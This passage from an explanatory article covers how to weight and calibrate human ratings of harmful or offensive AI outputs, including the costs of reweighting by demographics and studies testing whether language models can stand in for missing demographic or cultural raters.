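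Eckman and colleagues trained the small language model RoBERTa on each set and measured its calibration as the average gap between the predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of annotators who found it offensive. The skewed sets widened this gap but had little effect on the F1 scores for yes-or-no verdicts. PAIR brought the gap back to about the size it had with the representative set.

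The F1 scores barely moved, mostly because the skew changed few tweets' majority label. When the types differ from the real annotators by 30 points in each direction, the set skewed two to one lowers every tweet's share of "offensive" labels by about 10 points. A tweet that 90% of the population finds offensive drops to about 80%, which is a calibration error, but the majority label is still correct. The majority label changes only for tweets between 50% and 60%, and there were few of those, since only 267 of the 3,000 tweets had a share between 40% and 60%. F1 scores didn't clearly differ on these 267 tweets either, perhaps because a model can't reliably predict such close majorities from the text, whoever labelled it.

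Hate speech was rarer, at 17% of labels, and PAIR gave no clear improvement across all the tweets. On tweets that annotators disagreed on, it seemed to improve both calibration and F1.

The simulation tested PAIR under ideal conditions, because rater type was the only systematic cause of disagreement and Eckman and colleagues knew every rater's type. They point out that real developers would have to work out which characteristics affect the labels, ask raters about them, and find reliable population figures for those characteristics.

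### The price of large weights

Weighting replaces a steady error with a noisier estimate, because the result depends heavily on a few people. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of equally weighted answers that would be about as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

For the 1,000 raters, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. The margin of error grows from 3 points to 5. Weighting is still worthwhile because, by Meng's measure, which counts bias as well as noise, the unweighted ratings were only as accurate as a random sample of about 37 users. But the developer could have had the same precision from 180 younger and 180 older raters, for about a third of the cost.

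The loss of precision from reweighting grows quickly as a group gets smaller. If only 10 of the 1,000 raters were over 45, each would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be 40. One older rater who changed their mind would move the overall estimate by 5 points. PAIR's loss in the simulation was small by comparison, since nine labels with weights of 1 and 2 give as much precision as eight equally weighted ones.

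About 11 people in the late-2024 Prolific sample had not finished high school, and each would have to count about 14 times to match the Ipsos figure of 10.4%. That correction alone would cut the effective sample size from 1,510 to about 650. Researchers often cap the largest weights to limit the noise, but this brings back some of the bias.

### People whom no weight can represent

A group that is absent from the sample can't be weighted, because the formula divides by the group's share of the sample, which is zero. Researchers usually merge the missing group with a similar one. Merging early school leavers with people who finished high school, for example, means assuming that both would react alike to the remark about paying attention at school. MRP gives an estimate for an empty cell, but the estimate is a guess based on people in other cells.

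A sample can also include the right share of a group but the wrong mix of people within it. Suppose half of all older users are easily offended, and 80% of them would call model A's reply unsafe, compared with 20% of the other older users. The average for older users is 50%. But if easily offended people tend to avoid rating work and make up only a quarter of the older raters, the older raters' average is 35%. The developer's unweighted estimate is 30.5%. Weighting by age raises it to 32.5%, still far short of the true 40%, and the developer might wrongly believe it had fixed the problem.

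Reweighting a sample by demographics probably often fails to correct its judgements of harm, because demographics explain only about 5% of the differences in raters' strictness. The census weights in HUMAINE's ranking of chatbots have the same limit, since they can't make people on Prolific resemble those who would never join.

### Language models in place of missing raters

A developer that can't find raters from a certain group could ask a language model to answer for them. The model can answer as if it were a member of the group, or it can estimate how many members would object.

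*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested the first on 23 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, all well behind the best current models. The models rated the offensiveness and politeness of texts from POPQUORN and the intimacy of tweets. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings each demographic group gave.

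When the models were not told whom to imitate, their answers were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile, such as "Black" or "woman", generally improved the match for base models, which have only learned to predict text. But for models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, a Black profile worsened the match with Black raters. For offensiveness ratings, the match worsened by as much as if 30% of the model's answers had moved one step further from the raters' answers.

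The table shows what went wrong in the instruction-trained models' offensiveness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from the average rater | Change in the models' ratings after adding the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated the gap between Black and White raters by about half, and they produced a gap between women and men that hardly existed in the human ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes. Whether a profile improved the match also depended on the models' original ratings. The Black profile moved the offensiveness ratings in the right direction, but any increase in those ratings tended to take them further from people's. The models' politeness ratings had been too low for everyone, so profiles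 that raised them improved the match even for groups that were less generous than average.

Estimating percentages seems to work better. In the study by Amin and colleagues, a model matched the average of three to five women's ratings. But that is a low standard, because the average of four women's ratings is typically off by 25 points when a comment divides women evenly.

Letting the models reason before answering often made their estimates worse. Amin and colleagues concluded from the models' reasoning that the models had drifted away from estimating how many people would object and were instead judging the comment against a set of rules. People were also better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would disagree about. A developer looking for substitute raters needs this ability, because a model that predicts only the average person's reaction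 adds nothing to the raters the developer already has.

Saakyan and colleagues grouped raters by culture instead of demographics and tested whether four models could predict if most raters in each quadrant of the cultural map would call an item unsafe. Two were small models trained on such ratings, and the others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, received only a prompt. The models did better than a program that always answers "unsafe" on two of the three datasets, but not consistently on D3CODE, the only dataset with all four quadrants. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that language models shouldn't replace raters from different cultures.

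They had more success with a less ambitious task, flagging the items that need diverse raters. They trained the two small models to separate items that only one quadrant would call unsafe from items that every quadrant would call safe. The better model had an F1 score of 0.72. That improvement looks slight, because half of the test items were culturally sensitive and flagging everything would have scored 0.67.

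The model could still save money. Suppose it catches 72% of sensitive items and wrongly flags 28% of the rest, which would give the same score. If 11% of the items in a dataset are sensitive, it would flag about a third of the dataset. The developer would then send only the flagged items to a diverse panel and find 72% of the sensitive ones, compared with 33% if it picked a third of the dataset at random. However, the model first has to learn from items that a diverse panel has already rated.

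A model's guess can also fill an empty group in post-stratification. In the town where a fifth of people left school early, the school remark offends 60% of early leavers and 10% of everyone else, or 20% overall. A survey without early leavers would give 10%. If a model guessed that 45% of early leavers would be offended, the combined estimate would be 17%, so a guess that was 15 points too low would still cut the error in the town's average from 10 points to 3. But the developer couldn't check the guess, and it would be a poor basis for deciding how the chatbot should talk to early leavers. Surveying 25 typical early leavers would usually give an average within about 10 points of the truth, and the developer could also use their answers to judge how far to trust the model on the next remark.
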